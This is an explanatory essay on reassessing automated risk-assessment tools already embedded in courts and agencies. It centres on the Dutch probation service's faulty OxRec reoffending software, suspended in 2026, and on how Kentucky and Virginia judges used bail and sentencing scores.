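# Reassessing AI Tools Already in Use in Courts and Public Bodies

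## How automated tools become routine, and what it means to reassess them

Courts and public agencies have used automated tools for decades. Some are risk assessment tools, which are formulas or models that use facts about a person to estimate the chance of a future event. The Dutch probation service, for example, adopted one for reoffending in 2018. Others are ordinary software that keeps accounts or calculates benefits, and newer ones draft text. An institution usually examines a tool most closely when it adopts it. After that, the tool may become embedded, meaning that work passes through it by default, and nobody may ask again whether it works, is lawful and should stay in use. A reassessment is a fresh decision on those questions after adoption.

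When John Keith Walls was sentenced in Butler County, Kansas, the judge relied on a tool already in routine use to set the conditions of his probation. The tool was the Level of Service Inventory-Revised (LSI-R), a questionnaire that an assessor completes and scores. The resulting report put Walls in a high-risk, high-needs group. According to the appeal opinion, this allowed the court to place him under community corrections supervision. Walls wanted to check the questions, answers and scoring, but the district court refused him access. In *State of Kansas v. John Keith Walls* (2017), the Kansas Court of Appeals vacated the sentence and sent the case back.

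The score may have been accurate, but the person best placed to notice a wrong answer about his life could not see the answers. By contrast, Eric Loomis, the defendant in a better-known Wisconsin case, knew his score on COMPAS, a commercial risk assessment tool. But as Citron pointed out in *(Un)Fairness of Risk Scores in Criminal Sentencing*, he and his lawyers had no account of how the company Northpointe had calculated it, because its method was a trade secret.

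### How a tool drops out of sight

Kansas law attached a consequence to the score. Once a legislature or an agency does that, or makes a tool mandatory, nobody decides whether to use it in a particular case, so nobody has an occasion to ask whether it suits the case. A default can have much the same effect without any legal duty. *AI Social Responsibility as Reachability* (Basir, 2026) lists some ways an office can create one: document templates with a place for the score, rules that route cases by score band, and management dashboards that reward agreement with the recommendation. Officers then have to explain their decisions only when they depart from the score.

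A tool's output also becomes harder to identify once it is included in other documents. The judge received Loomis's COMPAS assessment as an attachment to the presentence investigation report, which covers the offence and the defendant's background. Anyone who later copies the result into a prison file or a parole summary may include the word "high" but omit the date, the software version and the population on which the developer tested the tool. Later readers will tend to take the word as the report writer's own judgement.

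Staff turnover also helps make a tool routine. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment with a risk tool in child protection, describes a service whose workers have limited experience and often leave. Within a few years, most of the staff in such an office may never have done the job without the tool, so they would know no other method to compare its output with. Whether this makes them worse at the work is an open question. The experiment ran for several years, but the paper leaves the effects on workers' competence to longer studies and allows that people may learn to make better decisions alongside an algorithm.

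Some tools have no adoption date. For example, a court buys a case management system, and three years later the supplier adds a feature that summarises filings or ranks them by urgency. The feature arrives in a routine update under the existing contract. If the court's checks apply only to purchases, the update does not trigger them, and staff may not think of the new feature as a separate tool.

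The last mechanism is the loss of a comparison, because when every case passes through a tool, no record remains of what officials would have decided without it. In bail cases, some of the evidence never exists. As *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) notes, nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done on release. An agency that wants to know whether its tool improved anything has to plan early, either by having officials decide some cases without the score or by having them record their own view before they see it.

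Sociologists of technology have a general account of this fading. In *Steps Toward an Ecology of Infrastructure*, Star and Ruhleder (1996) studied a software system for about 1,400 biologists and identified eight properties of infrastructure. Three of them bear directly on courts and agencies. Infrastructure is embedded in other structures and arrangements. People learn to take it for granted as they become members of a group, so only newcomers and outsiders still see it as something to learn about. And it becomes visible when it breaks. Star and Ruhleder also argue that whether something is infrastructure depends on a person's relation to it. A water system is background to a cook but the object of a plumber's work. Similarly, a risk score can be background to a judge and daily work to the statistician who maintains it, which suggests asking who, if anyone, maintains each tool.

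*Now You See It* (2021) sets out the limits of the idea that people notice a system again when it breaks down. It separates two explanations of why a technology works, one based on its design and the other on the people who constantly maintain and repair it. Failures are harder to notice in scores than in physical infrastructure. Everyone can see that a bridge has washed out, but a risk score that is wrong by a factor of two looks the same on the page as a correct one, and work continues as usual. Someone usually has to look for errors in such tools to find them.

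### Whether people stop checking

In psychology, automation bias is people's tendency to follow a system's output even when other evidence contradicts it. Complacency is their failure to monitor a system closely enough to catch its errors. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the experiments on both in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. They found complacency when people had several tasks at once and manual work competed with the automated task for their attention. It affected experts as well as novices, and simple practice did not remove it. Automation bias led people to miss problems the system did not flag (errors of omission) and to act on its wrong advice (errors of commission). Training and instructions did not prevent automation bias, which affected teams as well as individuals.

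If those findings carry over to public offices, a memo reminding staff to use their own judgement will do little. How far they carry over to judges is less clear. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, finds that risk tools have had at most a very modest effect on judges, and that the evidence does not suggest judges over-rely on them.

People may also learn a tool's faults and trust it less. This seems to have happened in Virginia after the state introduced risk scores for felony sentencing. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) reports that judges there showed leniency to young defendants despite high scores and used the scores less over time. In laboratory studies, people respond less to a system's advice once they believe it is less accurate, which may explain this. Frequent false alarms can have a similar effect, known as alert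 fatigue, in which staff stop reacting to warnings of any kind. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* describes both alert fatigue and the opposite possibility, that judges who frequently see recommendations come to respond to them more strongly.

The two bodies of evidence need not conflict, because judges and caseworkers work under different conditions. A judge sentences one person at a time, with lawyers arguing on both sides, while a caseworker has a queue and a deadline, which is closer to the conditions in the experiments on complacency. But the court studies cover only a few tools, nearly all of them American, and *Man and machine* calls for more research that follows overrides over time. Declining trust is also not the same as a reassessment, since officials may quietly disregard a score for years while the agency keeps paying for it and using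 it to sort cases elsewhere.

Basir argues for the pessimistic view in general terms. He expects the override rate, the share of cases in which the human decision departs from the tool's output, to fall with use. Officers defer without being coerced, because deferring is faster and becomes "normatively safe" once supervisors treat the score as standard practice. The agency then writes the practice into its procedures, cuts back on review because the tool seems reliable, and retrains the model on records that its own earlier scores helped to produce. Each step is defensible on its own. Basir sets out the sequence as a Petri net, a diagram in which tokens accumulate in places that represent conditions such as reliance or review capacity, so that an analyst can examine which combinations of these conditions the system can reach.

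This conceptual model includes no override rates from any agency and cannot show how often the sequence occurs, but it does help identify what to measure. For example, researchers have counted how often Spanish police officers accept the result of their domestic violence risk score. A low override rate could mean that staff have come to depend on the tool or that the tool is very good, and only the outcomes of the cases can show which.

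Banks (2026), in *Judges-in-the-loop?*, examines the human oversight that the European Union's AI Act requires and concludes that overseeing high-risk decision support is too big a task for judges alone. That seems right even for a judge with no automation bias, because a judge sees one defendant at a time and most of the important faults in a risk score show up only across hundreds of cases.

### Measuring whether a tool still fits

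Validation means testing a tool's predictions against real outcomes before or at adoption, and revalidation means repeating the test later. Both usually report two properties, and a good result on one can reassure an agency while the other deteriorates.

Calibration is how closely predicted chances match observed rates. Suppose a tool assigns each of 100 people a 20% chance of reoffending within two years. If the tool is well calibrated, about 20 of them will reoffend. Suppose only 10 do. If the true chance were 20% and the outcomes were independent, 10 or fewer people would reoffend only about six times in a thousand, so the agency has good reason to think the scores are too high. If the agency puts everyone who scores 15% or above under intensive supervision, all 100 people get it, although their observed rate of 10% is below that threshold.

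The size of the group matters a great deal. If the agency had looked at ten people and found one reoffender, the shortfall would have been proportionally the same, but a result that low would occur by chance about 38% of the time. A small agency may be unable to detect a twofold error from its own cases.

The other property is ranking. It is usually measured by the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen person who reoffended scored higher than a randomly chosen person who did not, with ties counting half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Suppose the example also includes a second group of 100 people, whom the tool scored at 40% and of whom 20 reoffend. Both groups' scores are then twice their actual reoffending rates, and the AUC over all 200 people is about 0.60. Halving the scores, to 10% and 20%, makes the calibration exact but leaves the AUC unchanged, because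 the AUC depends only on the order of the scores. An agency that publishes a steady AUC each year could therefore miss the error entirely.

Drift occurs when the people, law or practice to which an agency applies a tool change, so that the tool fits them less well. For example, the developer may have built the tool when 20% of people in a certain group reoffended, and that rate may since have fallen to 10%. A legislature may have redefined an offence, or staff may have started recording an answer differently. A formula that was wrong from the start is a different problem, and looking for changes will not reveal it.

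The tool may also have been right about the missing ten reoffenders. The agency supervised these people closely because of their scores, and the supervision may have kept them from reoffending. Comparing predictions with outcomes cannot show whether a tool exaggerates risk or a programme reduces it.

### Five forms of reassessment

Revalidation is the direct test for drift. Given enough cases, it can find poor calibration and weak ranking, either overall or within a group such as women or young defendants. It will also detect a fault that has been present since the tool was introduced, if the fault distorts the predictions. Revalidation is slow, because a tool that predicts two years ahead must be tested on cases at least two years old. It cannot establish whether using the score is lawful, or whether officials make better decisions with the score than without it.

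Outside auditors can take up those wider matters by comparing the software with its documentation, reading the statute, interviewing staff and asking whether the agency needs the tool at all. Their independence helps most where agency staff no longer notice the tool. But auditors need access, which a supplier may block by claiming trade secrecy, and they see the system only as it is at the time of the audit. They also have to know the system exists, which requires a register or inventory of the automated systems an institution uses.

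With continuous monitoring, the agency tracks figures such as the spread of scores, the share of missing answers and the override rate while the tool runs. A sudden jump after a software update shows up within days. Slow drift may also show up if someone compares the figures across years and not only weeks. An error present at launch is much harder to see because it is part of the baseline, and the agency still can't check predictions until the outcomes are known. Monitoring also needs someone with the duty and authority to act on it. In Loomis's case, the Wisconsin Supreme Court required a written warning to sentencing judges that risk tools need constant monitoring and re-norming as populations change, but those judges can't do either themselves.

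An agency can instead tie review to a change, such as a new version, an amended statute, or an extension to a new group of people. This rule suits tools that gain features through updates, and it directs effort to where something is known to be different. It works only if somebody recognises the change and reports it. It misses gradual shifts in the population and any original fault in a tool that nobody alters. Agencies usually carry out an impact assessment, a structured written review of a system's likely effects on people, before launch. It becomes a reassessment only if a rule of this kind, or a fixed timetable, makes the agency repeat it.

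A sunset clause ends a tool's authorisation on a set date unless the agency evaluates and renews it. Detecting faults depends on that evaluation. Under the other four forms, a tool stays in use if nobody acts, but a sunset clause requires whoever wants to keep it to make the case. An agency that cannot work without the tool may still renew it on weak evidence, and a fault that appears the month after renewal can continue until the next renewal date.

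## The Dutch probation service's reoffending score, 2018 to 2026

Three organisations make up the probation service in the Netherlands: Reclassering Nederland, a branch of the Salvation Army, and a foundation for offenders with addictions. In 2018 they adopted OxRec, the Oxford Risk of Recidivism tool, which estimates the chance that a suspect or convicted person will reoffend. The developers had validated it on Dutch data, but the service did not repeat the test after adopting it. In 2025 the Dutch justice inspectorate (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid) examined the software and found that it had never calculated the scores as the developers intended. The service stopped using OxRec on 12 February 2026, the day the inspectorate published its findings in *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* ("Risky use of algorithms").

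### What OxRec does

Probation officers write reports to advise prosecutors, courts and prisons. The reports cover a person's offence, record, circumstances and risk of reoffending, and recommend conditions such as treatment or a ban on visiting a certain place. The officer prepares each report using a structured questionnaire called the RISC, which covers nine areas of life, including housing, money, addiction and attitude. OxRec comes at the end, just before the officer's final judgement.

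The officer answers 13 questions about the person's sex, age, length of detention, current and earlier violent convictions, marital status, education, job, income, neighbourhood, alcohol use, drug use and mental health. Each answer has a weight. In the formula for violent reoffending, for example, being a woman subtracts 1.364 from the total and drug misuse adds 0.4117. The formula then converts the total into a percentage. The officer sees four percentages: the chance of any new offence and of a violent one, each within one year and within two.

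The two-year figures also determine a risk category. For reoffending in general, a chance below 30% is low, 30% to 50% is medium and anything higher is high. For violent reoffending, the boundaries are 10% and 30%. Someone with a 36% chance of any new offence and a 7% chance of a violent one is medium risk in general and low risk for violence.

The service made OxRec compulsory in every advisory case, and officers used it more than 43,500 times a year in 2023 and 2024. The software automatically copied the percentage and the category into the report, so the result reached the court whether or not the officer agreed with it. The inspectorate found references to OxRec in 97 published judgments, all of them to the general prediction. Dutch courts publish only some of their judgments, so the true number is probably higher.

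### Three errors in the software

The inspectorate checked the service's source code, version history and design documents, and compared the program with the formula the Oxford researchers had published. It found three errors, all present since 2018.

The most serious error was that the software swapped OxRec's formula for prisoners with its formula for everyone else. As a result, prisoners got scores that were too low, and people who had not been in detention got scores that were too high.

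The software also treated anyone with less than six months in detention as a non-prisoner. This error alone would have given those people the wrong formula, but because the software also swapped the formulas for prisoners and non-prisoners, they got the right one. If the service corrected only the swap, they would start to get the wrong one. State Secretary Rutte told parliament that the service had repaired the swap in autumn 2025 and had made some other changes. His letter, the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026), does not specify whether those changes included the six-month boundary. He promised a full check of the software before OxRec returned to use.

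The last error was in the general formula's weight for drug misuse. The published weight is 0.571, but the software used 0.512, which made drug users' scores slightly too low. OxRec is a Cox regression, a type of model in which each weight sets a multiplier for the rate at which people reoffend. The correct weight multiplies that rate by about 1.77, and the wrong one by about 1.67. If everything else had been right, a drug user who should have scored 30%, at the bottom of the medium category, would have scored a little under 29% and counted as low risk.

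### A formula from Swedish prisons

The formula suited the Dutch caseload poorly, so correct software would not have solved every problem. The Oxford researchers built OxRec in 2016 from the records of 37,100 people who had been in Swedish prisons between 2001 and 2009. The Dutch service applied it to prisoners, but also to convicted people outside prison and to suspects who might never be convicted.

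Before the service adopted OxRec, the developers tested it on 15,401 Dutch people from 2011 and 2012. This group had more drug use and more violent offences than the Swedish prisoners but reoffended less, and OxRec greatly overestimated their risk. The developers corrected this by lowering everyone's predicted chance of reoffending by the same factor, which fixed the average prediction but left the ranking of people by risk unchanged. The AUC, which measures how well the tool ranks people, was 0.68 in the Netherlands, against 0.75 in Sweden. On the scale that the inspectorate uses, this is a drop from "reasonable" to "limited".

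Changes to the questions may explain part of the drop. For 11 of the 13 characteristics, the Dutch definition differed from the Swedish one. In Sweden, a person counted as employed if they did at least four hours of paid work a month, while Dutch officers also counted volunteering and caring for children. The weight for having a job came from Swedes in paid work, and there is no particular reason to expect it to suit a Dutch volunteer. The researchers who ran the validation accepted that the new definitions might have made the predictions worse.

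The original Swedish formula also used two characteristics that the Dutch developers replaced with fixed values, while keeping the other Swedish weights. The service left out migration background because using it would have been direct ethnic discrimination. Instead, everyone received 30.75% of the weight for a migration background, because 30.75% of the Swedish prisoners had one. No Dutch data were available on severe mental illness, such as psychosis, so the formula treated everyone as free of it. A person with psychosis therefore got too low a score, and the officer had no way to enter the illness.

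According to the inspectorate, fixed values of this kind are normal when researchers calculate risks for a whole population but cause errors when an officer scores one person. The weights in such a formula depend on one another, so removing a characteristic properly requires recalculating all of them, which is called retraining. The service could have had the formula retrained during the Dutch validation, or later with the data it had collected since 2018.

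In NL Times' *Probation algorithm may be discriminatory, often underestimates chance of reoffending* (2026), Seena Fazel, one of the Oxford developers of OxRec, rejects the criticism that it relies on old Swedish data. He says he and his colleagues adapted the model to the Dutch population and published the results in a peer-reviewed journal. The disagreement is partly about what counts as adapting. Dutch data set the overall level of the scores, but the weights, which determine who scores higher than whom, still came from Swedish data.

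### How much difference the faults made

To estimate the combined effect, the inspectorate simulated every possible combination of answers, more than 2.9 million, and calculated each score twice. It did this once with the published formula and the Dutch adjustment, and once as the service's software did, including its errors and the two neutralised characteristics. In the table, the correct category is the one the published formula would have given.

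| Category from the service's software | General reoffending | Violent reoffending |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 78.8% | 94.2% |
| Too low | 14.4% | 4.2% |
| Too high | 6.7% | 1.7% |

For general reoffending, the software's percentage was too low in 75% of the combinations, by an average of 4.9 percentage points. Where it was too high, the average error was 6.2 points. Some errors in each direction exceeded 15 points. Errors in the violent score averaged about one point, because the two formulas that were swapped are more alike for violence. All 97 judgments cited the general score, which had the larger errors.

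Appendix B of the report describes no weighting for how often each combination occurs in practice, so a very rare combination counted as much as a common one. The 21% is therefore a share of possible combinations, and applying it to the service's 43,500 cases does not show that about 9,200 people a year got the wrong category. The press release, Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid's *Risky use of algorithms by probation services* (2026), put the error at "approximately a quarter of the recommendations", which rounds the figure up and treats it as a share of real cases.

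The lack of weighting could make a large difference. In a full list of combinations, half of the imaginary people have a severe mental illness, assuming the list included people with and without one, as the comparison seems to require. Fazel told NL Times that no more than 3% of people in comparable samples have one. Long detentions are probably also too common in the list, since three of the four possible answers about detention mean six months or more. Both features make underestimates more frequent in the simulation. If most people in the real caseload are suspects or others who have not been in detention, the swapped formulas would have raised most scores. The software may then have overestimated risk more often than it underestimated it, although the inspectorate stated the opposite in its press release.

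Fazel also thinks the inspectorate overstated the effect. He and his colleagues simulated 100,000 people and found an average difference in predicted risk of about 1%. As a developer of OxRec, he has an interest in the answer, but his objection is consistent with the problem with the weighting. The average could still be small if some people's scores had large errors, especially if scores that were too high cancelled out scores that were too low. His comments quoted in NL Times don't settle whether this happened, and he doesn't explain in them how he chose the characteristics of the simulated people.

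The service could settle much of the dispute by running corrected software on the answers officers have entered since 2018. This would show how many people got the wrong category because of the software errors. It could not show the effect of leaving out severe mental illness, which officers had no way to record.

Even then, the result would only compare one formula with another. The inspectorate did not test the faulty software against actual reoffending, so it is unclear how much worse the predictions were. The full formula it used as its standard is also unproven on Dutch cases, because the Dutch validation had left out the same two characteristics. The inspectorate writes that OxRec was never applied correctly, meaning that the software never followed the developers' design.

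It also did not examine whether wrong scores changed the officers' advice or the courts' decisions. In the letter from the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid, Rutte wrote that nobody can find this out now, because an officer's judgement cannot be reconstructed afterwards. A member of parliament later asked whether there were known cases of people who had demonstrably received unjustly heavy punishment because of algorithmic estimates. In Coenradie and Van Bruggen (2026), *Vragen van het lid Coenradie (JA21) aan de Staatssecretaris*, Rutte's successor answered no and referred to that letter. The answer is weak evidence that no such cases exist, since by the government's own account nobody could identify them.

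### Why nobody noticed

The validation before adoption could not have found the software errors because it tested the researchers' formula, not the service's program. The formula was public, so anyone with access to the program could have found the errors by calculating a few scores by hand and comparing them with the program's results. The inspectorate concluded that the service had too few software tests to detect the errors.

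No later check made up for this. The service had no policy of periodic validation and, at the time of the investigation, no plans for one. No single person or body was responsible for maintaining its risk tools. Expertise was spread across the three organisations, staff advised on the tools as questions came up, and the three boards made the decisions. The inspectorate's Arjen Schmidt told the Dutch broadcaster NOS that nobody checked the systems and that the service lacked the expertise to use them responsibly. The NOS story survives in a repost, waarmaarraar.nl's *Kans op herhaling criminelen jarenlang verkeerd berekend door reclassering*.

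European data protection law also required an impact assessment for each risk tool, because these tools predict behaviour from personal characteristics. The service had assessed its advisory process as a whole, but that assessment did not cover algorithms. A proper assessment might not have uncovered the swapped formulas, but it would at least have required someone to write down how the tool worked, what its risks were and how to reduce them.

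Besides OxRec, officers use three North American tools for men suspected or convicted of sexual offences, the STATIC-99R, the STABLE-2007 and the ACUTE-2007. The inspectorate found no errors in how the software calculated these, but it also found no Dutch validation of the STABLE-2007 or the ACUTE-2007. The Dutch study of the STATIC-99R used data from 1995 to 2002 and did not test the tool's calibration. The risk categories are also confusing, because "high" starts at a 19.6% chance of reoffending on the STATIC-99R but at 50% in OxRec's general score. Officers see only the category and the points for the sexual offence tools, so they could easily assume that "high" means the same level of risk in both.

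Officers were unlikely to notice anything wrong with OxRec. They often do not learn whether the people they advise on reoffend. The service saw this as a reason to give them a statistical tool, but it also meant that officers could not learn from experience that the scores were wrong. The program also did not show how much each answer contributed to the score, so officers could not see that it gave too little weight to drug use.

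The training encouraged officers to trust OxRec. An internal podcast told them not to push it aside, because their own judgement without it was as reliable as tossing a coin. Yet OxRec's own result on Dutch data was only "limited". The podcast also discussed cases in which the officer expected a medium risk and OxRec gave a low one. The officer could then check whether the percentage was only a point or two short of medium and adjust the professional judgement accordingly.

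Officers could depart from OxRec's score but had to give reasons. The program showed them the score and immediately asked for their final judgement. The inspectorate saw a risk of anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first number one sees. The five officers it interviewed said they gave OxRec as much weight as their own assessment and needed to think and explain less because of it. They said it could be decisive when they were in doubt. Some also stressed that they still had to justify their assessment in full and could depart from the score.

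In 2023 and 2024, the officer's final judgement matched OxRec's category in 78% of cases. The inspectorate could not establish how often officers would have reached the same judgement without the tool. An earlier study by researchers at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam found that the OxRec score and the person's criminal history had the most influence on the final judgement, though the researchers did not consider OxRec decisive. The OxRec score was the strongest factor in judgements about violent reoffending. These findings and the interviews make it likely that wrong scores changed at least some of the advice, but they do not show how often. In some of the 22% of cases where officers disagreed with OxRec, they may have been correcting its errors.

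#### The warning of 2020

The service received one public warning, about discrimination rather than the software. In 2020 Professor Gijs van Dijck argued in a Dutch law journal that the neighbourhood score could lead to ethnic profiling, because people with a migration background are concentrated in certain neighbourhoods. The service replied that OxRec contained no ethnic variables.

The warning reached parliament, where Van Nispen, a Socialist member, asked whether anyone had tested the algorithm for indirect ethnic profiling. Minister Dekker answered that the neighbourhood score selected people by socio-economic status and made the predictions more reliable. Their exchange, *Vragen van het lid Van Nispen (SP) aan de Minister voor Rechtsbescherming* (2020), contains no such test. Dekker's answer is also hard to reconcile with the service's claim in the same year that the neighbourhood score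 changed the predicted chance of reoffending by only 0 to 2% on average. If the effect was that small, the score added little accuracy to justify the risk of discrimination.

Van Nispen also asked how much insight the service had into the source code. Dekker said that the service understood the algorithm and that the developers had been open about their methods and had made their articles public. By then the software had contained the swapped formulas for two years. The minister's answer was about the published formula, and comparing that formula with the code would have revealed the errors.

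A 2021 framework for risk profiling from the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights classes neighbourhood scores and income as likely proxies for race or nationality. An agency may use such proxies only if it meets strict conditions, including showing that they substantially improve the tool and that no reasonable alternative exists. The inspectorate found that the service had met none of the conditions it examined and had taken no steps since 2020 to prevent, measure or reduce possible discrimination. It considers the current use of the two variables unlawful. The government has been more cautious. Van Bruggen told parliament that the service would investigate and would remove variables only if they led to an unjustified distinction between people (Coenradie and Van Bruggen).

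The inspectorate began supervising the use of algorithms in 2025 and chose the probation service for its first investigation, partly because of the earlier warning about discrimination. Its staff then read the code and found errors that nobody had suspected.

### Stopping the tool

In July 2025 the inspectorate told the boards of the three organisations about its first findings. OxRec stayed in use for another seven months, during which officers would have used it about 25,000 times at the earlier rate. The service fixed the swapped formulas in that period but did not change the Swedish weights or the definitions.

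The inspectorate thought it logical to suspend OxRec if the service could not fix all the faults quickly. But it said it had not studied the effects of a suspension, which the service had told it would be very damaging to operations. The service wanted to keep the tool, and no outside body seems to have checked its warning.

Parliament asked why the service had not stopped sooner. In Struijs and Van Bruggen (2026), *Vragen van het lid Struijs (50PLUS) aan de Staatssecretaris*, the state secretary replied that the change looked small but affected the daily work of many officers. The service needed time to make new working arrangements, and the government did not think a responsible pause was possible before 12 February. The Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Beslisnota beleidsreactie rapport Risicovol algoritmegebruik* (2026), an internal note written a week before the pause, also mentions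 coordination with prosecutors, the courts and the prison service.

This is hard to reconcile with the official description of OxRec. The service has always called it a support tool, and Rutte compared it to a mirror in which officers check a judgement they have already formed. Removing such a tool should not require months of preparation. One explanation is that the service depended on OxRec mainly for its procedures. The tool was part of the software, the report and the agreements with the courts, and changing all of these takes time even if every officer can manage without it. The interviews suggest that some officers had also come to rely on it for the judgement itself. Both explanations could be true, and the published documents do not show which mattered more.

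During the pause, officers still assess the risk of reoffending, using the RISC questionnaire and their own structured judgement, and a second officer or a group of colleagues reviews the result. This probably takes more staff time, and the government says it wants OxRec back for efficiency and consistency. It is unknown whether the advice has become better or worse. The pause makes it possible to compare judgements made with and without the score, but neither Rutte nor Van Bruggen mentioned a plan to do so.

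The sexual offence tools are still in use. The Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid did not consider it necessary to pause them, although the service has promised to include them in its improvement programme.

That programme is supposed to carry out all the inspectorate's recommendations. The inspectorate recommended that the service set up a governance structure for its algorithms, validate them periodically in a way that matches how officers use them, and retrain tools such as OxRec. It also recommended that the service recheck the software after every change, comply with the relevant laws and guidelines, and report on its progress every six months. Rechecking the software matters most for the errors described here, since another validation of the published formula would have missed them again.

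The Dutch validation of OxRec is being repeated, according to an entry from 16 February 2026 in the government's public Algorithm Register. The entry, *OxRec (Oxford Risk of Recidivism Tool)*, lists the tool's status as "in development" and states that there is always meaningful human intervention when officers use it. It does not mention the swapped formulas, so a defence lawyer who looked up the tool there would not learn that a client's old score might be wrong.

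Both state secretaries said they expected to report to parliament on the recommendations in autumn 2026. The government does not appear to have published that report by early October, and no date has been announced for OxRec's return.

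## Bail and sentencing scores in American courts

Dutch probation officers usually agreed with OxRec, and their service needed months to prepare to work without it. By contrast, many judges in Kentucky and Virginia did not follow the recommendations of their risk scores, which both states introduced to keep low-risk people out of jail. The scores also seem to have lost influence over the years, which is evidence against the idea that people always question a tool less once they are used to it.

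### Kentucky's bail law

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. The judge can release the defendant on a promise to return, or can require money bail, a sum the defendant must post before release. Pretrial risk assessment tools estimate the chance that a released defendant will miss a court date or commit a new crime.

Kentucky courts had used some kind of pretrial score since the 1970s, but not consistently. By 2010 the cost of jails and prisons weighed heavily on the state budget. In February 2011 the legislature passed a law requiring a risk assessment in every bail decision from that June. By default, defendants who ranked as low or moderate risk would go free at once without a secured financial bond, though judges kept the final say.

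A 2018 study by Megan Stevenson, an economist and law professor, found that the share of defendants who went free without posting bail rose by 13 percentage points in the months after the change, and by more among those at low or moderate risk. By the beginning of 2016, more than half of the initial increase had disappeared. "Judges were going back to their prior ways," Stevenson told The Intercept (2020).

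Many defendants who have to post bail do so and go home, so the number in jail can change much less than the number who owe bail. In a brief on the two states, Stevenson and Doleac (2018) found that the share of low-risk and moderate-risk defendants released before trial rose from 63% to 67%. If judges had always followed the default, it would have risen to 100%, so the law achieved about a ninth of the possible 37-point increase. Within a couple of years, the share was lower than before the reform.

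The law most likely caused the early rise, which came very soon after it took effect. The later decline is harder to interpret because these figures compare Kentucky only with its own past, and the mix of arrests or local policy may have changed over five years. If judges had only gone back to their old habits, the release rate would have returned to about 63% rather than fallen below it, so something else probably changed too. The falling share of people released without bail is better evidence of how judges behaved, because judges decide whether to require bail, while release also depends on whether the defendant can pay.

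Judges also varied widely. Some released more than 70% of low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without a secured bond, while others almost never did. The median judge released 37% this way, overruling the default about two-thirds of the time. The Kentucky Center for Economic Policy's *Disparate Justice* argues that a defendant's chance of staying in jail depends on the county. It found that nearly 60% of cases in the state were subject to money bail.

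In an overview for the Brookings Institution, Chohlas-Wood describes a study of Kentucky between 2009 and 2016 which found that judges' use of the tool did not affect some racial groups more than others. Such a finding needs to account for where defendants live. If judges in mostly white counties followed the default more often than judges elsewhere, white defendants would gain more from the reform even if every judge treated defendants of all races alike.

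### Virginia's sentencing score

Virginia introduced its score for a similar reason. In 1994 the legislature voted to abolish parole, and felony offenders then had to serve at least 85% of their sentences. According to *Assessing Risk*, the state adopted risk assessment to send fewer nonviolent offenders to prison and so offset violent offenders' longer stays. The legislature asked the state's sentencing commission to identify the 25% of nonviolent offenders with the lowest risk, so that judges could divert them. Diversion meant probation or another community sanction instead of jail or prison, or a shorter jail term instead of prison.

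The commission tested the tool in the late 1990s and extended it statewide in 2002. The tool applied to people convicted of drug, larceny or fraud offences for whom the sentencing guidelines recommended jail or prison, but excluded anyone with a past or current violent conviction.

The diversion rate among eligible offenders fell only from 34% to 33%, and the incarceration rate rose only from 81% to 82%. The median judge diverted only about 40% of the people recommended for diversion. The strictest judges diverted around 20% of them, and the most lenient almost 70%.

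*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) shows that judges did take the score into account, though these figures might suggest otherwise. It compares offenders whose scores fell just on either side of the cutoff for diversion. These offenders are nearly alike in risk, so a clear difference in their sentences must come from the recommendation. Those who just qualified for diversion were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter.

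Stevenson and Doleac compared the change in sentences for eligible offenders with the change for offenders whom the tool did not cover. They found no net effect on incarceration or sentence length, because judges gave less jail and prison time to people with low scores and more to people with high scores, and the two shifts cancelled out. In theory, crime should still have fallen, since more of the people behind bars would be those most likely to reoffend, but they found no robust evidence that reoffending fell.

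Age is part of the explanation. Young people reoffend more and therefore get high scores, but judges have long treated youth as a reason for leniency. If judges had fully followed the recommendations, the chance of incarceration for defendants under 23 would have risen by 15 percentage points relative to older defendants. It rose by 4. The judges gave up some of the crime reduction the tool could have produced when they went easier on young defendants. This was not necessarily a mistake, because a sentence also reflects how much blame a person deserves, which the score does not measure.

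The predictions were also weak. Even under ideal conditions, Stevenson and Doleac could explain less than 3% of the variation in reoffending, although the scores helped to sort people by risk. They also considered whether prison made high-scoring offenders more likely to commit crimes later, which would have offset the benefit of locking them up, but found that incarceration reduced reoffending for up to seven years after sentencing.

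Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence that the score changed racial disparities statewide, but disparities grew in the courts where the score appeared to matter most. Black defendants had higher scores on average, and judges were also more lenient towards white defendants with high scores than towards black defendants with the same scores. A judge's freedom to depart from a score can therefore protect one group, such as the young, while disadvantaging another.

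Stevenson and Doleac take the apparent decline in judges' use of the score as a sign that judges did not find it useful. The journal version of their paper, *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2024), again reports no detectable gain in public safety or fall in incarceration. *Judging Risk* found that use of the score varied widely among the state's judges, and a survey of the state's judges found them quite divided about using risk assessment in sentencing at all.

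### Why judges depart from a score

Judges may face public anger when someone they release commits a crime, but few people notice when they jail someone who would have done no harm. Kentucky's circuit judges, who try felonies, have to win elections, and Virginia's depend on the legislature for reappointment. Stevenson and Doleac think this makes judges in both states reluctant to release people, whatever the score. That could explain why judges followed so few recommendations, but not why the scores lost influence, because judges faced the same pressures before and after the reforms.

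Political pressure can also make a score more influential. Virginia's separate tool for sex offenders allowed longer sentences for those rated high risk and did not recommend shorter ones for anyone. Even so, sentences for sex offenders fell overall. One explanation Stevenson and Doleac offer is that a low score gave judges political cover for leniency they already thought was right. If so, the tool influenced sentences considerably, but in the opposite direction from what the state intended.

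Other places had different results. New Jersey's jail population fell sharply after a bail reform that included a risk tool. Its governor appoints the judges, and both governors of the period supported reform. The law also changed much besides the score, so the fall is weak evidence of the tool's own effect. In Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, courts adopted a pretrial tool in 2014, and Chohlas-Wood reports that release rates rose at about the same time while misconduct before trial stayed the same. A score's influence faded in Kentucky and Virginia, but those two cases do not establish that this usually happens.

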